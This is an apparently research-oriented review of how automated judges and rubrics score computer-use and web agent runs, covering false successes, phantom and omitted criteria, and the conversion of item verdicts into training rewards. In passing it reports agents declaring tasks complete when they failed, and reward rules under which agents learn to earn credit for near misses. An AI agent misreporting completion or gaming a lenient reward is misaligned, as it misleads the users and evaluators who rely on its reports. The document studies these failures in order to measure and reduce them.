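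OSReward-Hard is a subset of 284 runs, mostly ones that the annotators disagreed about. About 30% of the runs in the subset succeeded. Many of the failures end with the agent declaring that it has finished, and their records look like those of completed tasks. The subset is therefore a reasonable, though imperfect, substitute for a collection of near misses.

The best of the 27 judges in *OSReward* was right on 89.7% of all runs but only 69.7% of the hard ones. A judge that rejected every run would do as well on the hard subset. Across all judges, false successes outnumbered false failures by three to one, and in about two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task.

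Listing requirements is meant to prevent false successes, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it does. Every judge used the same prompt, which asks for an overall verdict without a list. Taking the majority verdict of three top judges gained only about one point over the best single judge. The paper suggests that prompting judges to verify completion explicitly might help more than combining several judges, but leaves testing this to future work.

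### One model, two kinds of judge

Sun and colleagues compared a single-pass judge with CUAJudge on these runs and on recorded runs from three older benchmarks. Both judges used Gemini 3 Flash. The single-pass judge rates each run from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as success. CUAJudge derives up to six key points from the task and checks them. Sun and colleagues simplified CUAJudge to a single call, dropping its separate steps for selecting screenshots and comparing the first and last screens.

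Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successful runs the judge accepts and the share of failed runs it rejects. A judge that rejected every run would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Runs | Single-pass judge | CUAJudge |
|---|---|---|
| OSReward, full set | 82.2% / 83.1% | 83.7% / 82.6% |
| OSReward-Hard | 57.4% / 64.8% | 63.4% / 62.5% |
| WebArena | 79.6% / 79.8% | 81.3% / 81.8% |
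| AndroidWorld | 88.3% / 89.6% | 91.2% / 90.7% |
| OSWorld | 80.3% / 73.7% | 83.4% / 78.2% |

CUAJudge is more accurate than the single-pass judge on every set, but its balanced accuracy is lower on both OSReward sets. On the hard subset, the published figures imply that the single-pass judge accepted about 54% of the failed runs and 84% of the successful ones, while CUAJudge accepted about 35% and 60%. CUAJudge therefore made about 37 fewer false successes and 20 more false failures, which made it more accurate overall. Its balanced accuracy was lower because its acceptance rate dropped more for successful runs than for failed ones.

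Accuracy rose because the subset has more than twice as many failures as successes. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, so it fell. On these runs, CUAJudge was stricter but no better at telling successes from failures. Sun and colleagues could have made the single-pass judge stricter without a list, for example by requiring a rating of 5.

(The figures for the full set don't convert in the same way. They would give CUAJudge fewer false successes on all 1,019 runs than on the 284 hard ones, which is impossible if both come from the same verdicts.)

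The WebArena result is more encouraging because both measures improved. But the gain in accuracy was only about 12 of 715 runs, and it varied by agent. CUAJudge was about 3 points more accurate than the single-pass judge on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 0.8 points less accurate on runs by Gemini 3 Flash.

Random variation could explain part of such a small gain. *OSReward* reports that 6 to 9% of verdicts changed when the same judge ran twice on the same input with some randomness in its output. On 715 runs, that would be 43 to 64 verdicts. If each change were equally likely to correct an error or create one, the number of correct verdicts would typically shift by about seven. Sun and colleagues used a setting that reduces this randomness, so their gain of 12 probably isn't all due to chance.

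Not every kind of list helps. OS-Themis, which splits a task into ordered milestones and checks them, reached 75.4% on WebArena, about 4 points below the single-pass judge. Sun and colleagues ran it with fewer milestones and screenshots than its designers intended, but in a separate test, restoring the original settings raised its average balanced accuracy by less than 2 points.

### Hiding the agent's reasoning

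The two judges in this comparison also receive different inputs. The single-pass judge gets the agent's reasoning and the last three screenshots. CUAJudge gets up to six screenshots, including the first and the last, but not the agent's reasoning.

The screenshots probably matter less than the reasoning. In *OSReward*, replacing the last five screenshots with the last three, or with the first and the last two, changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions changed 11.6% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

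Hiding the reasoning made judges slightly less accurate overall, but it also removes the agent's claims of success. CUAJudge may have avoided some false successes for that reason, with little help from the key points.

The extra work of checking a list is a less likely explanation, because repeating the single-pass judge doesn't make it much stricter on hard runs. When Sun and colleagues applied that judge ten times to each run, its accuracy on the full OSReward set rose from 82.2% to 83.5%, almost as high as CUAJudge's 83.7%. On the hard subset, it rose only from 57.4% to 58.5%, far below CUAJudge's 63.4%.

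A stronger model does cut false successes. The table shows approximate rates on OSReward-Hard for Gemini 3 Flash and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The single-call judge in the table comes from the OSReward benchmark and reads the last five screenshots and all of the agent's text.

| Judge | Model | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 86% |
| CUAJudge | Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 60% |
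| Single call | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 62% |
| CUAJudge | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 48% |

On this subset, replacing Flash with Pro has almost the same effect as replacing the single-call judge with CUAJudge. With Pro, the stronger model, CUAJudge still accepts fewer failed runs than the single-call judge, but the difference shrinks from 21 points to 7. CUAJudge with Pro also rejects more than half of the successful runs. Listing requirements may therefore be less useful for a model that is already strict.

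### Stronger models and better designs

The most striking result for rubric judges also mixes differences in model with differences in design. Rosset and colleagues report that the Universal Verifier has a false positive rate near zero, compared with at least 45% for the WebVoyager judge and 22% for WebJudge. The three judges ran on different models: GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and o4-mini.

The figures come from CUAVerifierBench, a collection of human-labeled runs by Fara-7B. Microsoft's annotators labeled 140 runs on WebTailBench, and annotators managed by Browserbase labeled 106 on Online-Mind2Web. Both groups labeled the process as well as the outcome, but the figures here concern only the outcome.

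Rosset and colleagues also ran the judges on other models. These are the results on the 140 internal runs, grouped by model:

| Model | Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| | Universal Verifier | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| | Universal Verifier | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
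| | WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| | Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

The false positive rate is 44 percentage points lower for the Universal Verifier on GPT-5.2 than for the WebVoyager judge on GPT-4o. Changing the model accounts for 35 of those points and changing the judge's design accounts for 9, regardless of which change is made first.

Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 raises the false negative rate by 20 points for both judges, while moving from the WebVoyager judge to the Universal Verifier lowers it by 12 points on either model. The stronger model makes a judge stricter, and the Universal Verifier's design recovers some of the successes that a strict judge would reject. Most of the drop in false successes comes from the change of model, but the Universal Verifier has a higher kappa on each model, which fits Rosset and colleagues' claim that its advantage comes from its design.

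*OSReward* gives independent evidence that GPT-5.2 is a strict judge. With the same prompt and no list, GPT-4o accepted 31% of the failed runs and GPT-5.2 accepted 8%. GPT-5.2 also rejected 27% of the successful runs, compared with 3% for GPT-4o.

The differences between designs are based on few runs. The published rates imply that 59 of the 140 internal runs failed. On GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier accepted about six fewer of these failed runs than the WebVoyager judge, and on o4-mini about four fewer than WebJudge. On GPT-5.2, it accepted one at most, compared with about six for the WebVoyager judge and four for WebJudge. The Universal Verifier accepted fewer failed runs in each comparison, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

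The internal runs also favor the Universal Verifier because Rosset and colleagues used them to develop it. They tested successive versions against the labels for these runs, and the annotators followed the same guidelines that the judge applies. Nobody had adjusted the two older judges to these guidelines, which include the rule about stopping before a purchase.

### What the rubric contributes

Even when the judges use the same model, they differ in far more than the list of requirements. Besides using a rubric, the Universal Verifier chooses screenshots for each criterion, scores the run twice and checks for side effects. It also gets both the action log and the final answer, while the WebVoyager judge doesn't get the log and WebJudge doesn't get the answer.

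Rosset and colleagues estimate informally that better rubrics produced about half of the improvement in kappa during development. But this estimate compares the Universal Verifier with its earlier versions, some of which had rubrics that invented requirements or counted one mistake several times. It shows that a good rubric is better than a bad one, but not how the judge would do without a rubric. When o4-mini scored runs with rubrics written by GPT-5.2, its false positive rate fell from 15% to about 7%, which also suggests that rubric quality matters.

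The two older judges offer another comparison, since WebJudge lists key points and the WebVoyager judge doesn't. With GPT-5.2 in both, WebJudge accepted slightly fewer of the failed runs on the internal set (7% compared with 10%) but rejected many more of the successful ones (57% compared with 44%). On the Online-Mind2Web runs, WebJudge had a false positive rate of 26%, compared with 28% for the WebVoyager judge, and a false negative rate of 29%, compared with 18%. WebJudge had the lower kappa on both sets.

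This gives little support for key points, but it isn't strong evidence against them, because WebJudge doesn't use the final answer and has strict rules about sorting and filtering, both of which could cause false failures. Xue and colleagues had found the opposite ranking in their own validation, where annotators didn't use the final answer either.

### Labels that changed

The 106 Online-Mind2Web runs should be a fairer test, since Rosset and colleagues didn't use them to develop the judge. The Universal Verifier accepted 8% of the failed runs as successes, compared with 28% for the WebVoyager judge and 26% for WebJudge on the same model. However, the annotators settled on the labels only after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdicts.

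Annotators labeled each run in two stages. In the first, they saw the task, the run and the Universal Verifier's rubric, but not its scores. In the second, they saw its verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. They changed 34 individual outcome labels. Of these, 31 went from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. The other three went from failure to success, two in agreement with the verifier and one against it.

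The agreement figures before and after imply these counts for the 106 runs, after combining the annotators' labels:

| | First labels | Labels after seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 29 | 17 |
| Successful runs the judge accepted | 11 | 11 |
| Successful runs the judge rejected | 18 | 6 |
| Failed runs the judge accepted | 4 | 4 |

The judge's verdicts are the same in both columns, but changing the labels raised its kappa from 0.39 to 0.63 and lowered its false negative rate from 62% to 35%. The headline results for these runs use the later labels and average three runs of the judge, which gives a kappa of 0.58.

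Rosset and colleagues compare that 0.58 with the agreement between two annotators, which was 0.57 at the first stage and 0.53 at the second. They conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This doesn't hold for the first labels, where the judge's kappa was 0.39 and the annotators' was 0.57.

The later labels may still be more accurate. In the Porsche run, for example, the annotator could check the screenshot for the cheaper car, and a label changed for that reason has improved. The 31 changes toward failure are also less lopsided than they look, because the judge was much stricter than the annotators. It had rejected 18 runs that the combined labels counted as successes and accepted only 4 that they counted as failures, so most possible corrections were toward failure.

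But people can also accept a detailed explanation that is wrong. Rosset and colleagues could have measured this by showing annotators some equally detailed arguments for incorrect verdicts. If the annotators had often agreed with those too, their later labels would be less trustworthy. The first labels aren't fully independent either, since the annotators had already seen the judge's list of criteria.

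The Universal Verifier's false positive rate is about 5% with either set of labels. It accepted 4 of 77 failed runs by the first labels and 4 of 89 by the second. Its lead over the other judges is less certain, because their published rates use the second labels. If the WebVoyager judge on GPT-5.2 had accepted all 12 runs that the second labels changed to failures, its rate by the first labels would be about 17% instead of 28%. On the same assumption, WebJudge's rate would be about 14% instead of 26%. The Universal Verifier would still accept the fewest failed runs, but its lead would be about half as large.

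Rosset and colleagues also compared the judges on nearly 3,000 runs without human labels, treating the Universal Verifier's verdicts as correct. WebJudge accepted 49% of the runs by a GPT-5 agent on Online-Mind2Web that the Universal Verifier rejected. The comparison counts each of these disagreements as WebJudge's error, even when the Universal Verifier was wrong to reject the run. The figure therefore shows how often the two judges disagreed on these runs, but not which one was right.

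### Errors in other human labels

AgentRewardBench also has mistaken labels. Rosset and colleagues rejected 8 of the 30 labeled successes they re-examined, all from runs that ended within the step limit. In one of the 8, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

If 27% of all the labeled successes were wrong, as in the audit, a perfect judge would reject them and appear to have a recall of only 73%. Wrong labels could then explain part of the low recall of strict judges such as WebJudge with o4-mini on this benchmark. But the audit covered only 30 runs, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. It also couldn't detect runs that the experts had wrongly marked as failures.

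Sun and colleagues checked official benchmark labels more cautiously. VeriCUA contradicted the label on 81 of 814 recorded runs. A model from a different family then judged those 81 runs without seeing the label or VeriCUA's verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA on 51, agreed with the label on 20 and was unsure about 10. Two models can make the same mistake, but the second couldn't copy the first one's verdict. Human annotators could also judge disputed runs without seeing the earlier verdicts.

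### The experiment that would settle it

To isolate the effect of listing requirements, researchers would need to have the same model judge each run twice, changing only whether the prompt includes the list. Both times, the model would see the same screenshots, action log and final answer, and give a single overall verdict.

A third version of the prompt could tell the model to check every requirement before deciding, without giving it a list. If this worked as well as the list, the benefit would come from the reminder, as *OSReward* suggests it might. A fourth version could use the list but ask about each item in a separate call, to test whether the extra calls matter.

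The runs should include near misses and a similar number of successes. Most judges can already reject obvious failures, so a test with few near misses could hide any benefit from listing requirements. Without successes, a judge that rejected every run would get a perfect score. Annotators should finish labeling before they see any judge's rubric or verdict.

The test would also need more failed runs than most of the existing sets contain. Suppose a list of requirements corrects the judge's verdict on 20% of near misses but introduces an error on another 10%. Researchers would need about 230 near misses to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. The internal part of CUAVerifierBench has 59 failures of all kinds.

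An easy way to produce near misses is to change one condition in a successful run's instruction, for example by lowering a price limit until the chosen item is too expensive. The run is then known to be a failure without further labeling. But the agent's filters would no longer match the instruction, which could make these failures easier to detect than real ones such as the Porsche run.

None of the studies above runs this experiment. WebGym's test comes closest because it compares the same models with and without a rubric. But the rubric also adds questions and may change the screenshots, and Bai and colleagues don't report how many of the failed runs were near misses.

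## Errors in writing the list of requirements

A judge that works from a list can misread the evidence for a sound requirement, or it can read the evidence correctly but check it against a list that doesn't match the task. Bai and colleagues blamed overly strict rubrics for the successes their judges missed. Lists can also be too lenient, and some errors can lead to either a wrong pass or a wrong fail.

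### How a list can be wrong

| Error in the list | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement is missing or too loose | The user wants exactly one new video, but the list only requires that a new video exists | False success |
| Phantom criterion: a condition the user never set | A link to the event page, when the user only wanted to find an event | False failure |
| A related but wrong quantity | The number of remote job postings instead of the number of people who work remotely | Either |
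| One mistake counts against several criteria | A wrong neighborhood costs points for the neighborhood and again for the hotels in it | False failure if points decide the verdict |
| A criterion counts although its "if" condition isn't met | The list requires both organic blueberries and the ordinary ones meant as a substitute | False failure |
| A method replaces the goal | The list requires sorting by price instead of choosing the cheapest car | Either |

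If a requirement is missing from the list, a run that fails only on that requirement passes. A vague criterion can also let a failed run pass. *RubricArmor* (2026), a study of rubrics for text answers, gives an example of each: a factual error that goes unnoticed because no criterion covers it, and an incorrect answer that meets a criterion that is too loosely worded.

The remote-work example comes from Rosset and colleagues, who let an AI agent revise the Universal Verifier's prompts. Some rubrics tested the wrong quantity and passed failed runs, so the agent added a rule that each criterion must test exactly what the task is about. The same error can also reject a correct run, as when a web agent correctly reports the number of workers but the rubric requires the number of job postings.

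Counting one mistake several times matters only when points decide the verdict. If a run must meet every requirement, one failed criterion is enough to reject it. Rosset and colleagues avoid penalizing a mistake twice by judging each criterion on the information the agent had at that step. One task asked the agent to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. The judge deducted points when the agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not when it then looked up Timberlake's net worth.

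The score is a fair measure of how well the agent worked, but the user still got the wrong answer. A judge that accepts any run above a point threshold could pass this one because the rubric penalizes the error only once. The Universal Verifier avoids this problem by judging the outcome in a separate call.

Conditional criteria can also cause errors in the other direction. In the AirAsia task, a judge that wrongly concluded there were no direct flights would drop the criterion for the seat price, the part the agent got wrong.

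### Phantom criteria in the Eventbrite task

Rosset and colleagues show how much phantom criteria can matter by scoring the same run with an old rubric and an improved one. The user asked the agent to use Eventbrite to find a live music event in Nashville on the coming Saturday, and then to find songs on Spotify by any of its performers.

| Criterion | Old rubric | Improved rubric |
|---|---|---|
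| Event name, time and place | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ticket price | 0/1 | – |
| Link to the event | 0/1 | – |
| Names of all performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Spotify search for at least one artist | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Three to five songs per artist | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Links to Spotify | 0/1 | – |
| Total | 5/9 (56%) | 5/6 (83%) |
| Verdict | Failure | Success |

The agent earns five points with or without the three phantom criteria, but they raise the maximum score enough to turn a success into a failure. With a pass mark of 80%, even one of them would have caused the failure, because 5/7 is 71%.

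The improved rubric also contains invented details. The user didn't ask for the names of all the performers or for three to five songs per artist. These criteria did no harm here because the agent happened to meet them, but an agent that found two songs by one artist could unfairly lose a point.

In another example, the user wanted the cheapest hotel in Jakarta with a score of at least 8, then the name and address of the closest coffee shop. The run scored 2 out of 8 on the old rubric and 9 out of 9 on the improved one. Rosset and colleagues count two phantom criteria in the old rubric, the total price and the hotel's street address, worth four points together. But without them the run would still have failed, with 2 out of 4. The rest of the change came from the points for the hotel itself, where the run got none on the old rubric and full marks on the new one. The old criterion may have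 required the agent to report the hotel, although the user only wanted details of the coffee shop.

A criterion can also be partly legitimate. In a LinkedIn task, the user wanted recent job openings for computer vision researchers in Seattle. The old rubric required details of three to five jobs, including each job's requirements, and a separate item required a log of the agent's search steps. The run scored 0 out of 4 on that rubric. It scored 3 out of 3 on the improved rubric, which required only the title, company and posting date.

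All three examples are successful runs that the old rubric rejected, so they show only the benefit of removing criteria. Removing criteria also raises the scores of failed runs. If an agent has failed for a reason the rubric doesn't cover, a phantom criterion may be the only thing that stops the judge from accepting the run.

The WebJudge prompt addresses this by prohibiting any requirement the user didn't state, but that also excludes unstated requirements that are real. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,147 pairs of text answers with rubrics written by people, gives the example of a walking tour for the elderly, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user doesn't mention them. Rosset and colleagues use a slightly looser rule that allows whatever the task makes necessary, but the model still has to decide what is necessary.

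### A small model of the errors

A simple calculation shows how these errors affect the verdict. Suppose a judge uses an all-pass rule, under which a run succeeds only if it meets every listed requirement. Let

- n be the number of requirements the task really has
- r be the chance that the judge wrongly rejects a requirement the agent met
- a be the chance that it wrongly accepts one the agent broke
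- m be the chance that the list omits a requirement.

Consider a near miss that breaks exactly one requirement. The judge can't catch the mistake if the requirement is missing, which has probability m. If it is on the list, which has probability 1 − m, the judge misses the mistake with probability a. To accept the run, the judge must also correctly accept the other n − 1 requirements. The chance of a false success is therefore

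P = (m + (1 − m)a)(1 − r)^(n−1)

A correct run passes with probability (1 − r)^n. The table uses n = 6, r = 3% and a = 20%. These rates are illustrative and don't come from a study of any judge.

| List | Accepts a near miss | Accepts a correct run |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17% | 83% |
| 5% chance of omitting each requirement | 21% | 83% |
| The same, plus a phantom criterion that half of all runs fail | 10% | 42% |

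(The formula assumes that the list includes the n − 1 requirements the agent met. Allowing for omissions there too changes the results by less than one percentage point.)

A single phantom criterion halves both the number of correct runs and the number of near misses that the judge accepts. The judge's false positive rate therefore looks better, but in a test with equal numbers of correct runs and near misses, about 80% of the accepted runs are correct with or without the phantom criterion. Because the judge is stricter but no better at telling correct runs from near misses, a low false positive rate is poor evidence that a rubric is good.

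Omissions matter more as judges get better at checking. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of broken requirements instead of 20%, a 5% omission rate doubles its false success rate on near misses, from about 4% to 8%. A judge that made no checking mistakes would still accept 5% of near misses.

Replacing a goal with a method adds a phantom criterion and removes a real requirement, which can be worse than either error alone. Suppose a list for the Porsche task requires the agent to sort results by price instead of finding the cheapest car. The agent did sort the results, so the failed run meets all five items. With the same rates, the judge would accept it 86% of the time, compared with 18% if the list had kept the real requirement. WebJudge is less rigid because it gives one overall verdict.

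The model also predicts that a judge rejects more correct runs when the list is longer. Sun and colleagues found that VeriCUA accepted a smaller share of successful AndroidWorld runs as the number of hard requirements grew. Tasks with more requirements may also be harder to check for other reasons.

The calculation assumes that all these errors are independent, which is probably too optimistic about omissions. The agent and the judge are both language models reading the same instruction, so the judge may tend to overlook the same conditions as the agent. If the list omits 5% of requirements on average but 15% of those that agents break, the judge accepts 27% of near misses instead of 21%.

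### How often do lists omit a requirement?

No published study of web agents appears to report how often a model leaves a requirement off its list. The closest measurements come from other kinds of task and are not reassuring.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tested rubrics for legal work on mergers and acquisitions. The expert rubrics for the four test tasks had 58 to 73 criteria each. The researchers had GPT-5.6 search the deal documents in five ways and collect a large pool of possible criteria, which covered 87.6% of the expert ones. But when they ranked the pool without looking at the expert rubrics, the top 60 criteria covered only 34.9%. A different choice of 60 from the same pool would have covered 87.6%.

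The model had therefore generated most of the missing criteria, but the ranking had left them out. The ranking favored criteria that resembled many others in the pool, so it could discard an important requirement that came up only once. GPT-5.6 also determined which criteria matched, and no person checked the results.

Web tasks have far fewer requirements, so ranking matters less, but a limit on the number of list items can still force omissions. The version of CUAJudge that Sun and colleagues tested checks at most six key points. If a task has eight requirements, the judge must combine some or leave some out.

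Zhang and colleagues compared model-written rubrics with human ones that mostly had four to six items, closer to the length of a web checklist. The best method covered 53.8% of the human criteria. If a web judge omitted requirements at that rate, it would accept 49% of near misses under the small model above. Judges were about 27 percentage points less accurate with model-written rubrics than with human ones.

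The real rate for web tasks is probably much lower, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult cases in which the worse answer often looks better. They also found that models struggle mainly with implicit requirements. An instruction to find a certified Porsche from 2019 or later within 200 miles states nearly everything the judge needs. Omissions should be more common for tasks such as planning a trip, where users leave more requirements unstated.

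Studies of agents have checked the quality of lists in ways that don't measure the omission rate. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), human experts rated milestones that a model had written for tasks in graphical interfaces. They judged whether the elements described in the milestones existed, whether the order made sense and whether the level of detail was right. The average rating was 4.42 out of 5, and 87.7% scored at least 4. A list could get full marks on all three criteria and still lack a necessary step.

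*Web-Shepherd* (2025) presents a model that writes a checklist for a web task and uses it to score each of the agent's steps. GPT-4o compared these checklists with reference ones, which could reveal missing requirements, but the paper reports only overall quality scores. A review of 30 successful and 30 failed runs found that invented checklist items were among the three most common sources of error. A typical one relied on a filter that the website didn't have.

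Researchers could use WebGym's data to measure omissions with little effort. For many of its easier tasks, GPT-4o wrote the instruction from selected facts in a rubric, so the list of requirements existed before the instruction did. Researchers could have a model extract a list from the instruction and count how many of the original facts it recovered. People would need to check that the instruction mentions each fact, since GPT-4o could have dropped some. With 300 tasks of four facts each, an omission rate of 5% would mean about 60 missing facts, enough to estimate the rate to within one or two percentage points.

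### Giving a judge a better rubric

Another way to measure the harm from bad lists is to replace them and see how the verdicts change. Rosset and colleagues first ran the Universal Verifier on several models, with each model writing its own rubrics. They then had every model score the same 140 runs again using GPT-5.2's rubrics. In each cell, the first number is the result with the model's own rubrics and the second is with GPT-5.2's.

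| Scoring model | False positive rate, outcome | Kappa, outcome | False positive rate, process |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% → 34% | 0.53 → 0.54 | 41% → 32% |
| o4-mini | 15% → 6.8% | 0.59 → 0.66 | 24% → 21% |
| o3 | 6.8% → 6.8% | 0.72 → 0.72 | 21% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1% → 3.4% | 0.72 → 0.70 | 12% → 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% → 12% | 0.68 → 0.74 | 29% → 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% → 3.4% | 0.70 → 0.68 | 26% → 9% |

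For o4-mini, the new rubrics cut false successes from nine to four out of 59 failed runs. The counts for GPT-4o and o3 barely changed, probably for different reasons. GPT-4o still accepted about 20 of the failed runs, so most of its mistakes seem to come from checking the evidence rather than from the list. The rubrics that o3 wrote may already have been about as good as GPT-5.2's. *Web-Shepherd* similarly reports that better checklists made its scores more reliable, but that the ability of the scoring model limited accuracy even with the reference checklists.

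The published rates imply that false successes across the six models fell from 51 to 39, while false failures rose from about 92 to 98. GPT-5.2's rubrics may therefore be slightly stricter as well as better.

The effect on the process score was much larger. This score comes directly from the rubric's points. A false positive here is a run that scores at least 80% although human annotators judged that the agent had worked poorly. The false positive rate fell for all six models, and by more than half for three of them. The outcome verdict changed less, probably because the model makes it in a separate call and can override a bad criterion. WebGym's judge and VeriCUA derive their verdicts directly from the list, so they can't correct for a bad criterion in this way.

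Even the gain for o4-mini could be partly luck. When Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier repeatedly with identical prompts, its kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, a spread as large as o4-mini's improvement. They attribute the variation to randomness in how the model writes the rubric. This variation also misled the AI agent that revised the prompts. The agent rejected one set of changes because kappa had fallen, then accepted the same changes after measuring how much the results varied.

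The test compares models that all wrote their rubrics with the improved prompts, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Rosset and colleagues' anecdotal estimate that rubric design produced about half of their gain in kappa. It also doesn't show whether GPT-5.2's rubrics had fewer omissions, fewer phantom criteria or both.

The Universal Verifier's majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because every round uses the same rubric. VeriCUA instead drafts two or three rubrics and combines them in another call. This should help remove a phantom criterion that appears in only one draft, but the model could also remove a real requirement that only one draft found.

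Drafting the list more times may not find many missing requirements. Karkehabadi and colleagues found that generating more criteria in the same way added at most 1.5 points of coverage, while searching the documents in a new way added 6 to 10 points. For a web task, a judge might find more requirements by drafting one list from the wording of the instruction and another from what could leave the user dissatisfied.

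### Should the author of the list see the run?

Researchers disagree about how much the model should know when it writes the list. The Universal Verifier hides the agent's run until the rubric is finished, so that the model can't fit the criteria to what the agent did. In the Porsche task, for example, a model that had watched the agent sort the results might make sorting a criterion and give the agent full marks for it. Zhang and colleagues likewise had people write their rubrics without seeing the answers.

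Sun and colleagues have VeriCUA inspect the device or the recording before it writes the requirements, because a model without information about the application may refer to a file or button that doesn't exist. Web-Shepherd's checklists contain the same error where they refer to filters that the website doesn't have.

To keep the run from influencing the requirements, VeriCUA requires every hard requirement to be justified by the instruction. Information from the device can be used only to interpret the instruction and find evidence. For example, the judge can look for evidence in the folder where an app keeps its notes, but it can't make that folder a requirement. If the user wants the lowest brightness, the requirement is the minimum the system allows, not a setting of 0.

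The same distinction would improve WebJudge's rule about sorting. Xue and colleagues could make choosing the cheapest car the key point and treat the sorted list as one way to prove it. An agent that compared every price by hand could then pass, and an agent that sorted the list but chose the wrong car would fail.

Both approaches use information from the run, but the Universal Verifier does so only after it has written the rubric, when it decides which conditions apply and corrects false assumptions. This order makes it harder for the agent's behavior to shape the requirements. However, the corrections mostly address assumptions already in the rubric, so they may not add a requirement that the model would have included only after seeing the website.

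*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that a model left to choose its own criteria may overlook details or add constraints. It guides the model by setting boundaries for each category of task while adapting the criteria to the instruction. Its judge was 86.7% accurate on recorded runs, and training with that judge raised an agent's success rate by 4.23 percentage points. Those figures don't measure whether the model overlooked fewer details or added fewer constraints.

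A judge could also look at the first screenshot in a trajectory, which shows the website before the agent has acted and so reveals none of the agent's choices. The screenshot might show that a shop has no price filter, although many filters appear only after a search.

Neither group has isolated the effect of showing the run to the model that writes the list. Rosset and colleagues hid the run and separated writing from scoring at the same time, so the improvement could have come from either change. Sun and colleagues don't compare VeriCUA's rubrics with ones written from the instruction alone. A direct test would take tasks that some agents completed and others failed, and have a model write a list after seeing each run. If seeing the run makes the model too lenient, lists written after failed runs should omit the requirement that the failed run violated more often than lists written after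 successful runs of the same task.

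## Turning item verdicts into a training reward

A judge that checks six requirements produces six verdicts, but most training methods need a single number for the whole run. Combining the verdicts leniently can reward a near miss even when every verdict is correct, while combining them strictly can leave the agent with almost no successes to learn from.

### Four ways to combine the verdicts

Let vᵢ be 1 if the judge finds requirement i met and 0 if it doesn't, let wᵢ be the points for that requirement, and let K be the number of requirements. The reward R can then take four forms:

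| Rule | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass product | R = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_K | WebGym |
| Points average with a threshold θ | R = 1 if Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ ≥ θ, otherwise 0 | Fara-7B's rubric verifier, with θ near 0.8 |
| Average with mandatory items | R = (product of v over the mandatory items) × (average of v over the others) | Mind2Web 2 |
| Final overall verdict | R = J(task, run, v₁, …, v_K) | Universal Verifier, OS-Themis |

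In the last row, J is another model call that reads the item verdicts and outputs 1 or 0. Mind2Web 2 scores a part of the task as zero if any mandatory item in it fails, and gives partial credit for the other items.

A developer can also drop the threshold and use the average itself as the reward. WebShop, a simulated online shop that Yao, Chen and colleagues released in 2022, is an early case. Its reward for buying a product is

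r = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + price within the limit) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The price term is 1 or 0, and r_type lowers the reward if the agent bought the wrong kind of product. Suppose a user wants a machine-washable shirt in black, size M, for under $40. This request has one attribute, two options and a price limit. An agent that buys the right shirt in the wrong size meets three of the four requirements and earns 0.75, although the user would probably return it.

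WebShop reports the average reward, multiplied by 100, separately from the share of runs that earn the full reward. When Yao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an agent first trained on human examples, the average rose from 59.9 to 62.4, but the share of full successes stayed essentially the same, going from 29.1% to 28.7%. The agent got better at partly matching requests without fully meeting them more often.

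### How a near miss earns a reward

Suppose a run meets five of six equally weighted requirements and the judge gets all six verdicts right. The average is 5/6, or 0.83, so with a threshold of 0.8 the run counts as a success despite the missed requirement, and a more accurate judge wouldn't change that.

The problem grows with the length of the list because a fixed threshold allows more misses. A run that misses one of K requirements scores (K − 1)/K, so a threshold of 0.8 allows one miss on a task with five requirements and two on a task with ten.

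The effect on training depends on how the method uses the rewards. Many recent studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts each task several times and learns from how its attempts compare. Each run's advantage is

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the actions in a run more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Take a group of four runs on a task with six requirements. One run meets all six, two meet five and one meets three. These are their advantages:

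| Rule | Meets six | Meets five | Meets three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pass product | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Average with a threshold of 0.8 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Average without a threshold | +1.15 | +0.23 | −1.61 |

With the threshold, the agent learns as much from the near misses as from the real success. The plain average favors the success but still makes the near misses slightly more likely. Only the all-pass rule discourages them, though the rule with mandatory items would too if the near misses had failed a mandatory requirement.

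Developers also use thresholds to choose training examples. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected runs by an agent that uses both a graphical interface and a command line. They had GPT-5.4 score each run from 0 to 1 and kept the 4,923 runs that scored at least 0.75, so the training examples can include partial successes.

However, GPT-5.4 scored each run as a whole, so it could give a low score to a run that missed one important requirement. A fixed average over six items would give that run 0.83 no matter which item it missed.

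### Too few successes to learn from

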